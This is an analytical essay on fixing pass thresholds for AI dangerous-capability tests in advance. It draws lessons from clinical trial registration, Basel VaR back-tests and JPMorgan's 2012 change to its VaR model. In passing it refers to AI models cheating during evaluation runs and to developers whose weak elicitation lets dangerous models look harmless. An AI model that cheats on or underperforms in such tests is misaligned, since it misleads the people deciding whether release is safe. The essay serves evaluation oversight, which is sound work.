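Most of the plan for the 100-question test contains nothing hazardous. The developer could publish the limits, the number of runs, the treatment of lost answers and the consequences, and deposit only the questions, answer key and prompts with a third party. A reader could then check that a result of 15 led to a second run rather than a pass, without learning anything about toxins.

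### What the published standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit. Criterion 6(ii), on interpreting the results, is the closest to preregistration. To meet the minimum, a developer must report what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also report whether it had preregistered these interpretations, publicly or with a credible third party.

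Read literally, this wording gives full credit to a developer that admits it preregistered nothing. McCaslin and colleagues clearly want more, since they argue that preregistration would protect against changing the standard after seeing the results, and they allow later changes of interpretation only if the developer acknowledges them. But STREAM grades how clearly a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a limit that almost any model would pass.

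Their model answer for 6(ii) shows how much a rule can leave open even when it looks exact. The imaginary developer gives two government institutes a list of five conditions and promises to raise the model's risk level if at least three are met:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time.
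- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that safe release requires stronger safeguards.

An outsider could check the first three conditions from the figures. The fourth depends on what counts as "major", and the fifth depends on votes that the panel may cast after seeing the results. Because a model must meet three conditions to reach the higher level, one that turned every novice into an expert and never resisted an attack would stay at the lower level if it met no other condition.

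*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers an evaluation from start to finish in six phases. The evaluator sets goals and success criteria, chooses methods and specifies the analysis, then writes a project plan. At step 3.2, before collecting the main data, the evaluator submits everything so far to a time-stamped repository, where others may comment. At step 6.4, after drawing conclusions, the evaluator completes the registration with a final report that explains any departure from the plan. The process is meant for evaluators of all kinds, but Carro and colleagues consider it most useful for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure.

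Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators may return to an earlier phase. They run pilot tests after registering and may adjust the procedure if these reveal problems. In step 5.1, they explore the full data, look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before carrying out the planned analysis. That may be sensible for a study of how a customer-service system behaves, but in a test that decides whether to release a model, an adjustment at this point would be a retroactive change. The final report should then print the original verdict next to the revised one.

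Government guidance so far concentrates on choices that come before setting a threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to specify an evaluation's purpose before they develop or run it, and to define in advance the capability it measures. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, including what score should count as a pass. The guidance builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March.

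### An empty field in 635 records

Published records contain almost no sign that evaluators preregister. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combined reports from leaderboards, developers and researchers into one collection covering 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. Each benchmark's record has a field for a link to a preregistration. That field was filled in for 0.0 per cent of benchmarks, which means none, since a single link would have rounded to 0.2 per cent.

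Evaluators may still have fixed criteria in advance. The same collection has no temperature recorded for 93.9 per cent of results, although every model runs at some temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are). The median benchmark has 10.7 per cent of its documentation filled in. Ghosh and colleagues also left commitments made before a run mostly to separate preregistration systems, because they thought evaluators would resist having to report things with no published trace. A plan lodged in confidence with a government institute would leave no public link.

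The field is also poorly suited to counting pass criteria because it is attached to the record for a benchmark, which many developers may use for different purposes. A pass criterion belongs to one developer's decision, and the benchmark's record has no obvious place for it.

But a reader could not check, for any of the 635 benchmarks, whether a reported score had met a criterion fixed beforehand. Preregistration protects readers only if they, or someone they trust, can compare the plan with the result. Ghosh and colleagues, who preregistered their own literature review, say reports should mention hashes of non-public preregistrations, so even a developer that keeps its plan private could leave a public trace of it.

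### Registering before the model exists

A preregistration's date shows that the plan is older than the published result, but the developer could still have run the test in private before registering the plan. Clinical trials take months to produce results, but anyone with access to an AI model can test it in an afternoon and register a plan the next morning.

Thomas and colleagues address this problem for researchers who use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of texts. Such a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. This is a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Under their protocol, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released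 afterwards, because nobody can have tried the prompts on a model that does not exist yet. The rule has to be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies, so the researcher might name the model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which the effect was absent. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. The reviews predate the public release of capable language models, so presumably none were AI-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so any claim that some treatment had reduced eating between the two days would be wrong.

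They tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording, the examples in it, the randomness settings and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53 per cent of the pairs. They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model to be released.

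| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks across the whole series of 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Hacks on the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, failed on the first model after it | 1 | 5 |

The last two rows show the preregistered test. Thomas and colleagues registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.4 was missing from the preregistration's list of pilot models. The omission did not make their result look stronger, because all five hacks on the model before GPT 5.4 would also have failed on Grok 4.20.

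The 53 per cent threshold is loose, since a model guessing at random would reach it about 31 per cent of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59 per cent, which only two of the 184 usable results in the food task reached. Of those 184 results, 24 per cent reached 53 per cent, while 27 per cent of hacks worked again on the next model. Hacking one model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next, as the protocol intends, but the remaining false results were about as common as if the researcher had picked a configuration blindly. Hacks carried over more in the review task, where about 12 per cent of all results were hacks but 26 per cent of hacks worked again.

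A researcher who deliberately registers the most promising configuration does a little better, but in tests by Thomas and colleagues at least 60 per cent of such hacks still failed. When the plan was restricted to one company's models, at least 50 per cent failed, though there were few cases. When Thomas and colleagues built real effects into the food data, measurements with the next model detected them about as often as repeat measurements with the same model. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

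A developer testing whether its models are dangerous could register its threshold before training the next model. It could not then fit the threshold to that model's score, although it might predict the score from the trend of earlier models. Registering the threshold shortly before release would be a much weaker safeguard, because staff usually test unfinished versions during training and so learn something about the result.

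The prompts cannot carry over in the same way. Thomas and colleagues see a benefit when a configuration that worked on one model fails on the next. In a capability test, the same failure would make a dangerous model look harmless. The developer should therefore fix the limit and the amount of elicitation early, but write the prompts for the new model once it exists.

### Sealed scores and an error budget

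The Discovery Certification Protocol, by Ning and colleagues, tests claims that an AI research agent needed its experiments to produce something useful, such as a faster way to search a database. It checks whether a similar agent could have achieved the same score without the experiments. Here a high score is good and the people making the claim want to pass, but they have the same incentive to choose the rules after seeing the results.

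Evaluators register the task, model, budgets, stopping rules and statistical analysis before the agent starts. They then use the registered rule to choose the agent's final output. This output and the competing outputs are final before anyone sees their final scores, and the same program scores them all. Evaluators therefore can't drop an attempt because it scored badly, or choose a definition of success because it favours a strong attempt.

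The first check is whether the output beats a simple baseline by a registered minimum. For the second, fresh agents get the same starting information and budget but none of the first agent's experimental results. If any of them comes within a registered distance of the original score, by whatever method, the claim fails. If none of n agents succeeds, the upper limit on the chance that a further agent would is

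1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 0.01 and 96 agents the limit is 4.7 per cent, just under the 5 per cent that Ning and colleagues had registered as the maximum. An optional third check compares agents that receive true experimental feedback with agents that receive uninformative messages.

Each check can go wrong by chance, so Ning and colleagues give the whole audit an error budget of 5 per cent, the most that the combined risk can reach. In their main audits, four parts of the analysis get 0.5 per cent each and three get 1 per cent each. Every audit that starts uses up its share, even if it breaks down, so each restart uses up more of the budget.

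The same accounting would work for the 100-question test. If a developer wanted five runs, any one of which would be enough to pass, it could allow a model with a true rate of 20 per cent a 1 per cent chance of passing each run. The limit for each run would then have to fall from 13 to 10.

Ning and colleagues treat "inconclusive" as a separate verdict, and record whether the cause was an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. One audit, on data from radar returns, was inconclusive about the effect of feedback. Agents with true feedback matched the original score in 16 of 30 attempts, and agents without it never did. Somebody choosing the rule after seeing those results could easily have declared success, but the registered minimum effect was 0.30 and the lower end of the estimate was 0.094. A separate check on the uninformative messages also failed, because its interval reached 0.129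 and the limit was 0.10. The claim had passed another check, with no successes in 96 attempts.

That second check is also limited, because if a fresh agent had a 1 per cent chance of matching the score, all 96 would still miss it 38 per cent of the time. A pass means that success without the experiments is probably rare under the registered conditions, but it doesn't rule it out.

In the radar audit, Ning and colleagues also had to change their rule for classifying agents that ran out of time. They reported the result under both the original and the amended rule, and the final verdict was the same. In the database audit, the pass on feedback depends on a correction to the program that applied one of the registered rules. The protocol calls for an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the sealed test and countersign the result. Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves,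 and none of their passes has a formal certificate.

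## How clinical trials fix, amend and record their criteria

Clinical researchers have dealt with late changes to pass criteria for decades. They write dated plans and try to keep the results from anyone who can change a criterion. Suppose a company has developed an antibiotic with milder side effects than the standard one and wants to show that it cures nearly as many patients. The company is the sponsor, the body responsible for the trial. It will randomly assign 400 patients to each drug and use blinding, which means that neither the patients nor their doctors will know who gets which drug.

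### One trial from protocol to report

| Step | What it fixes | Who can still change it | Who knows results by drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Which patients may join, the main outcome (cure after 14 days), the pass mark, the number of patients, the outline of the analysis | The sponsor, freely | Nobody |
| Ethics approval | The approved version of the protocol | The sponsor, with the ethics committee's agreement except in an emergency | Nobody |
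| Registry entry | A public, dated summary of the design and main outcome | The sponsor, but earlier versions stay visible | Nobody |
| Statistical analysis plan | The exact calculations and the treatment of missing data | The sponsor's statisticians, until unblinding | Only the monitoring committee and its statistician, if patients have already joined |
| Recruitment | Each patient's treatment | The sponsor can amend the protocol, again with approval | The monitoring committee and its statistician |
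| Blinded data cleaning | Corrections to the data, and which patients each analysis includes | The sponsor's data staff and statisticians | The same |
| Database lock | The data | Nobody, unless the sponsor documents a reason to unlock it | The same |
| Unblinding | The verdict, which follows from the plan and the data | Any change is now retroactive | The trial's statisticians, then the sponsor |
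| Report | The published account | The authors, by a published correction | Everyone |

The ethics committee's task is to protect patients, but its approval also puts a dated copy of the protocol outside the sponsoring company. If the company later wants to measure cure after 28 days instead of 14, it has to explain the change to a committee that gains nothing if the trial succeeds.

Registering a trial makes part of its plan public. Leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient joined. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see when a sponsor changed the main outcome. But an entry may list "clinical cure" without defining it, and it need not state the threshold for success. The registry's staff also don't compare the entry with the eventual paper, and researchers who have made this comparison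 often find that the main outcome is different.

Statisticians often finish the analysis plan while patients are still joining the trial, which is acceptable because they do not know which group is doing better. If the staff can see who got which treatment, the same date on the plan is much weaker evidence that the criteria were chosen without knowledge of the results. This matters in judging the changes made during ACTT-1, a blinded trial of a Covid-19 drug, and PACE, an unblinded trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome.

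During data cleaning, the staff might discover that 12 patients never had a bacterial infection. They have to decide whether to exclude these patients before the treatment codes are revealed. They can see whether each patient recovered, but not which drug an exclusion would help. The staff settle such questions and lock the database before a statistician adds the codes and runs the planned analysis.

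A trial's result is a comparison between two groups, so sponsors can hide it by hiding the codes that show which group each participant is in. A test of one AI model against a fixed limit has no such codes, and anyone who sees all the marks can add them up. The developer could come close to hiding the result by giving each grader only a few questions, or by mixing in unlabelled answers from other models.

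### How much worse the new drug may be

The company only has to show that its antibiotic is not much worse than the standard one. The non-inferiority margin is how much worse it can be and still pass. This margin is the closest thing in a trial to an evaluation threshold.

The margin depends on how well the standard drug works. Suppose earlier trials found that it cured 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14 to 26. To be cautious, the statisticians use the lower end, 14. A new drug that was 14 points worse than the standard one might be no better than the placebo. If doctors insist that the new drug keep at least half of the benefit, the margin is 7 points.

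In the trial, 340 of the 400 patients on the standard drug recover, or 85 per cent, compared with 328 on the new drug, or 82 per cent. The difference is −3 points. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/400 + p₂(1 − p₂)/400],

where p₁ and p₂ are the cure rates for the new and standard drugs. This gives −3 ± 5.1, or −8.1 to +2.1. To pass, the whole interval must lie above −7, so the new drug fails. If the sponsor widens the margin to 10 points, the same data pass.

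With a 10-point margin, a drug could pass here even if it might keep only 4 of the 14 points of benefit. A drug that is truly 7 points worse has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing with the original margin and about a 19 per cent chance with the 10-point margin. The wider margin would not look strange in a published paper, since regulators have accepted it for several infections.

When the whole interval must clear the margin, the result is judged by the unfavourable end of the interval instead of the central estimate. This allows for luck, as the limit of 13 did on the 100-question test.

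The sponsor also has a reason to choose a wide margin at the start. If the two drugs are equally good, a trial needs about 547 patients per group for a 90 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 7 points, but only about 268 with a margin of 10. Preregistration does not remove this incentive, so regulators look at how the sponsor derived the margin as well as when.

Careless work makes non-inferiority easier to show. If many patients in both groups stop taking their pills, the difference between the groups shrinks. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better, this would make the sponsor's claim harder to prove. Statisticians therefore usually analyse non-inferiority trials twice, once with every patient and once with only those who followed the protocol, and the plan should specify whether the drug must pass both analyses. Weak elicitation similarly makes it easier for an AI model to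 pass a dangerous-capability evaluation.

A sponsor may also fail to show that its drug is better and then claim that it is at least not inferior. If no non-inferiority margin was recorded beforehand, that claim means little, because the sponsor can choose a margin just wide enough for the confidence interval it has already seen.

Even a well-chosen margin can let accepted drugs become less effective over a series of trials. If the new antibiotic is really 7 points worse than the old one and becomes the standard, the next drug may be 7 points worse again. After two such trials, doctors could be using a drug that works no better than placebo. Researchers call this biocreep, and the remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the original drug's benefit over placebo.

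### Who sees the results while the trial runs

Someone has to watch a trial's results as they come in so that patients don't keep receiving a treatment that is harming them. In large trials, this is the job of an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. A separate statistician prepares the results for each treatment group for the committee's closed meetings. The committee gives the sponsor only a recommendation, usually to continue the trial.

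The sponsor can still see that 668 of the 800 patients, or 83.5 per cent, recovered. That figure would be the same whether 85 per cent recovered on the standard drug and 82 per cent on the new one, or the other way round. The sponsor can therefore check its assumptions about the overall cure rate without learning which drug is doing better.

Repeated looks at the results raise the risk of a false success, much as repeated runs of an AI test do. If the committee for a placebo-controlled trial declared success as soon as the P-value fell below 0.05, five evenly spaced looks would raise the chance of declaring a useless drug successful from 5 to about 14 per cent. The committee needs stricter limits for the early looks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice, a trial with one interim look halfway through stops there only if the P-value is below about 0.005, and the limit at the end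 is about 0.048. The two looks split the 5 per cent between them, like the shares of the error budget that Ning and colleagues set for their audits.

Blinding can fail. If the new antibiotic turned patients' urine orange, their doctors would soon guess who was taking it. The sponsor can also learn something from the committee's recommendation. If the committee recommends continuing, the sponsor can infer that the drug has not yet done extremely well.

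The committee's knowledge of the results also limits what it can safely suggest. Suppose it sees that patients on the new drug recover by day 28 but not by day 14, and advises the sponsor to move the main outcome to day 28. The change would be retroactive even if the sponsor knew nothing about the results, because the committee chose the outcome after seeing them.

### Changes written into the plan

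Sponsors can avoid some of these problems by deciding on possible changes beforehand. An adaptive design is a trial plan that allows specified changes based on the trial's own data. With 400 patients per group, the antibiotic has about a 79 per cent chance of passing if both drugs cure 85 per cent of patients. If both cure only 80 per cent, outcomes vary more, so the trial needs about 500 patients per group for the same chance. The protocol could therefore require a statistician to calculate the cure rate for both groups combined halfway through the trial and use it to reset the number of patients, up to 500 per group.

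Other adaptations require someone to look at each treatment's results separately, for example to drop the less effective of two doses. The plan must then specify who may see those results, what result triggers the change, and how the final analysis accounts for having chosen the better-looking dose.

*Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it that September with the label "Not for implementation" (FDA, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, 2025). In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still listed the guideline as under consultation, with a request for more examples of Bayesian methods, which combine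 new data with earlier evidence (EMA, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*).

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft covers planned changes but not unplanned ones, such as amendments that a monitoring committee proposes. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and industry groups mostly praised the draft but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design, because a conventional design seems to need less justification. The objection is reasonable for a change that depends only on the overall cure rate. It is weaker when someone has to see the results for each drug, because then more people could leak them or act on them.

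The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer that significantly changes such a device normally has to submit it for review again. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the future changes, assesses their risks and benefits, and sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them. It also fixes acceptance criteria, the results that each new version must achieve. The manufacturer may release a new version without another application only if it meets these criteria.

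The manufacturer of software that flags bleeding on brain scans could plan to retrain it every year and release each new version only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity, measured on fresh scans, is above 90 per cent. A version that finds 465 of 500 bleeds has a sensitivity of 93 per cent with a lower end of 90.8, so it passes, while one that finds 455 has a lower end of 88.5 and fails. The criterion should not compare each version only with the previous one, because that would allow biocreep. If each version could be up to 2 points worse than the last, five updates might take the sensitivity from 93 to 83 per cent.

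The manufacturer thus commits to a pass criterion for software it has not yet built, as an AI developer would by registering its threshold before training the next model. In the manufacturer's case, however, the FDA holds the plan and generally must agree to any change in the criteria.

### What the rules require

ICH's 1998 guideline E9 sets out the basic statistical rules. Researchers must name the main outcome and any non-inferiority margin in the protocol. They must finish the analysis plan before unblinding and formally record when they did each. Under E9, redefining the main outcome after unblinding is almost always unacceptable, and researchers can treat a result as confirmatory only if the protocol or an amendment provided for the analysis.

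E9(R1), a 2019 addendum, deals with events after treatment starts that affect what the outcome means. Suppose some patients on a new antibiotic get worse, take a second antibiotic and recover. The researchers could count them as cured, count them as failures, or estimate what would have happened without the second drug. Each choice answers a different question, and E9(R1) asks researchers to choose the question before the calculation. METR's three ways of treating cheating runs also answered different questions.

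ICH's E6(R3) guideline on running clinical trials covers approving amendments, protecting blinding and documenting changes to data. ICH finished the guideline's principles and first annex in January 2025. The second annex, on trials that use routine health data or take place partly outside clinics, followed on 3 June 2026, according to *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*. ICH guidelines take effect through national rules, which differ. The United Kingdom has legally required compliance with the principles, but not the whole guideline, since 28 April 2026, according to *Clinical trials for medicines*, guidance from the British medicines regulator, MHRA. China began full implementation on 31 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *China Revises Good Clinical Practice Rules*.

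The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* lists 34 minimum items for a trial protocol, including how the researchers will tell others about important amendments. For the final report, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, ask authors to describe and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes and analyses. Journals can ask for a completed checklist, but an author who leaves out a change can still mark the item as complete, so an editor has to compare the paper with the protocol to find the omission.

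American law also regulates the electronic records. Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* adds: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself, and let the FDA inspect and copy it. They must also keep a dated history of changes to their computer systems' documentation.

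If someone changed the margin in such a system from 7 to 10, an inspector would see both numbers, the time and the user account that made the change, but not what that user had heard about the results. The rule on audit trails does not require a reason for each change, although E6(R3) calls for one where appropriate. If managers agreed on the new margin in a meeting, the trail would record the change only once someone entered it.

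The requirement has also been weaker in practice than as written, because the FDA chose to interpret Part 11 narrowly and use its discretion about enforcing the audit-trail requirement. It did so after complaints that some readings of Part 11 would raise costs and discourage new technology. The complaints were mainly about the rules on audit trails and on checking and copying records. Other rules on keeping accurate trial records still apply.

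### Heart trials before and after registration

It is hard to measure how much these rules change results, because regulators introduced many of them at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had supported and that each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

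Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. A drug's benefit is harder to show against an effective treatment than against a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo rose only from 60 to 64 per cent. Industry helped fund 23 of the 25 later trials, and one would expect its money to produce more positive results, not fewer. Unpublished failures were also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

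Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome. Even if all seven showed a benefit, so did 10 of the remaining 23, or 43 per cent. Unspecified outcomes therefore cannot account for the whole drop, although researchers who named a main outcome in their paper may have chosen it after seeing the data.

The main objection is that heart medicine changed too. David Gordon, a director in NHLBI's division of cardiovascular sciences, told Scientific American that the early trials may have been "the proverbial low-hanging fruit", because death rates from heart disease were much higher in the 1970s and it was easier to find treatments that helped. Kaplan and Irvin accept that better routine care could explain part of the decline. NHLBI also became more involved in running trials, participating directly in nearly 80 per cent of the later ones. Because every earlier trial was unregistered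 and every later one registered, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

Deaths offer a rough check, since researchers have much less room to redefine them. Five of the earlier trials found significantly fewer deaths with treatment, compared with at most one of the later ones. A real decline would suggest that the later treatments were less effective, and not only that researchers could no longer choose their outcomes. But the numbers are small, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

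"Registered" here means only that the trial was in the registry before publication. Kaplan and Irvin list start years before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, for 18 of the 25 later trials. Researchers must therefore have registered these 18 after the trials began, in some cases years after. For many of them, researchers had probably fixed the main outcome in a protocol long before registration, in which case the registry entry only made an existing choice public.

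The later group provides the best evidence that free choice of outcomes matters. Twelve of those 25 trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to make such a measure the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original main outcome. That is 48 to 56 per cent, close to the rate before 2000. Changes in medicine between the two periods do not affect this calculation, but it cannot show that the earlier researchers actually chose their outcomes this way.

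## How banks set and change thresholds for their models

Banks use models to predict their losses. One model might estimate how many borrowers will stop repaying, and another how much the traders could lose in a day. These estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money when its model underestimates losses, until those losses occur.

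Banks have their models validated, ideally by people who neither built nor use them and have no stake in the result. For fifteen years, the main American document on validation was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Under it, validators examined a model's design, monitored the model in use, and compared its predictions with actual outcomes.

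Suppose a credit model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and the bank has decided beforehand that the model fails, and will be rebuilt, if more than 230 do. Banks choose such limits themselves for most of their models. For models of trading losses, international regulators have chosen the limit and published the arithmetic behind it.

### The Basel back-test

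Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a trading model gives a one-day 99 per cent VaR of $10 million, losses should exceed $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an exception. A back-test counts the exceptions over the past 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce two or three in that time.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which regulators from many countries agree on common standards, divides the possible counts into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. If the days are independent, the chance that a correct model has exactly x exceptions is

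C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250 − x).

For x from 0 to 4, this gives probabilities of 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent, which add up to 89.2 per cent. A correct model therefore falls outside the green zone in 10.8 per cent of years.

The table compares a correct model with one whose VaR covers only 98 per cent of days, so losses exceed it twice as often as they should. The bank multiplies its measured risk by the multiplier to get its capital requirement. The original multipliers date from 1996, and the current ones are in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*.

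| Exceptions | Chance with a correct model | Chance with 98% coverage | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase over green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 3.00 | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
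| 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

Under the original rules, a bank whose ten-day VaR averaged $50 million needed $150 million of capital in the green zone, $170 million after five exceptions and $200 million after ten. The current multipliers are half as large, but they apply to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, while the back-test still uses VaR. The penalties have hardly changed as a proportion of green-zone capital.

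The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones instead of a single pass mark. With a cut-off of five exceptions, regulators would reject 10.8 per cent of correct models and accept 43.9 per cent of models with 98 per cent coverage. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject a correct model, but they would accept 97 per cent of models with 98 per cent coverage and 78 per cent of those with 97 per cent coverage. No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so a bank in the amber zone can present more evidence about its model, although the standard still provides for extra capital. The plan for the 100-question AI test similarly required a second run for scores from 13 to 19.

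The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing that many or fewer. That number is five, with a chance of 95.88 per cent. Because five exceptions already count as amber, a correct model has a 10.8 per cent chance of landing in amber or red, rather than about 5 per cent. Over five separate years, it has more than a 40 per cent chance of leaving the green zone at least once.

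These figures assume that exceptions are independent, but in practice they often cluster. A model that does not account for rising volatility may have no exceptions for two years and then eight in a month. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks in their 2011 guidance to look for clusters of exceptions as well as count them.

### When the regulator fixes the threshold

A bank that chose its own boundary after the year ended could greatly improve its chance of staying green with a small change. A model with 98 per cent coverage stays green 43.9 per cent of the time when amber begins at five exceptions, but would stay green 76.4 per cent of the time if amber began at seven. No bank can make this change because the regulator publishes the same table for all banks, which also lets outsiders who know a bank's number of exceptions work out its zone.

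The Basel Committee also sets most of the rules for counting exceptions. A bank compares its VaR with both the actual profit or loss for each day and a hypothetical one that assumes its positions stayed as they were the evening before. It counts exceptions separately for each and has to use the higher total. Otherwise it could report whichever count was lower, for example the actual one if the day's trading had offset a large loss on the previous evening's positions.

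If the bank cannot compute the VaR or the result for a day, the day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data for a bad day. Counting lost answers as correct serves the same purpose in the AI test. The bank must also document and explain every exception. It may leave an exception out of the count if it can show that the loss came from a risk the model does not cover, and that the bank already held more capital for that risk than it lost that day. It must notify the supervisor when it does this, and the supervisor can object.

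Fixing the threshold does not remove every incentive to understate risk. The Basel Committee set the penalties to bring an inaccurate model back to the 99 per cent standard. If daily results follow the normal curve, the 99 per cent VaR is about 13 per cent higher than the 98 per cent VaR. A model with 98 per cent coverage should have five exceptions in 250 days, which raise the multiplier by 13 per cent, so the penalty seems to cancel the saving from the lower VaR.

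But a model that should have five exceptions often has fewer, and in the green zone its bank faces no penalty. Under the current multipliers, a bank that understates its risk in this way needs about 4 per cent less capital than a bank with a correct model, averaged over every possible count of exceptions. The supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model has to offset this advantage. Understating risk on an AI capability test brings no automatic penalty, because there are no daily losses to check the score against.

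A threshold set by a regulator can also be loose. Each trading desk is tested separately, in addition to the test for the whole bank. A desk loses the right to use its model for capital if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level. If a desk's losses exceed its model's 99 per cent VaR on 5 per cent of days, five times too often, the desk still has a 52 per cent chance of staying within the limit of 12. It might still exceed the limit of 30, or fail a separate test that compares the profits and losses in the risk model with those from the bank's own pricing systems.

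Regulators can also change a threshold after the results. Markets fell so sharply in early 2020 that many banks had a run of exceptions. In June 2020, the European Union amended its rules so that supervisors could let banks leave out exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model. The amendment retroactively changed which cases counted, but it did so openly, in a legal text with an end date, and supervisors outside the bank decided each case. The change was reasonable because higher capital requirements in a crisis can make banks cut lending, but the exceptions came from the kind of market in which a loss model matters most.

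The Basel standards bind a bank only once its country adopts them. *The Tower of Basel III*, a comparison by the consultancy Grant Thornton of the latest reforms in the EU, the UK and the United States, calls their implementation fragmented. The numbers in the table are the international standard, so a particular bank may not have to apply them today.

### JPMorgan's new model

A fixed limit is of little use if a bank can change the model that calculates the number being limited, as JPMorgan Chase did in January 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and a task force at the bank published its own account the same year.

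JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank had an internal limit of $125 million on firm-wide VaR at the 95 per cent level. In mid-January the office's trades pushed the firm over that limit for several days in a row.

Senior managers at the bank, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, first approved a temporary increase in the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They knew that the investment office expected approval of a new VaR model. The new model took effect on 30 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although nobody had sold anything to reduce the risk.

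The record of the limit increase included a number, an approver and an expiry date. The change of model had a much larger effect than that increase, but it did not alter the limit.

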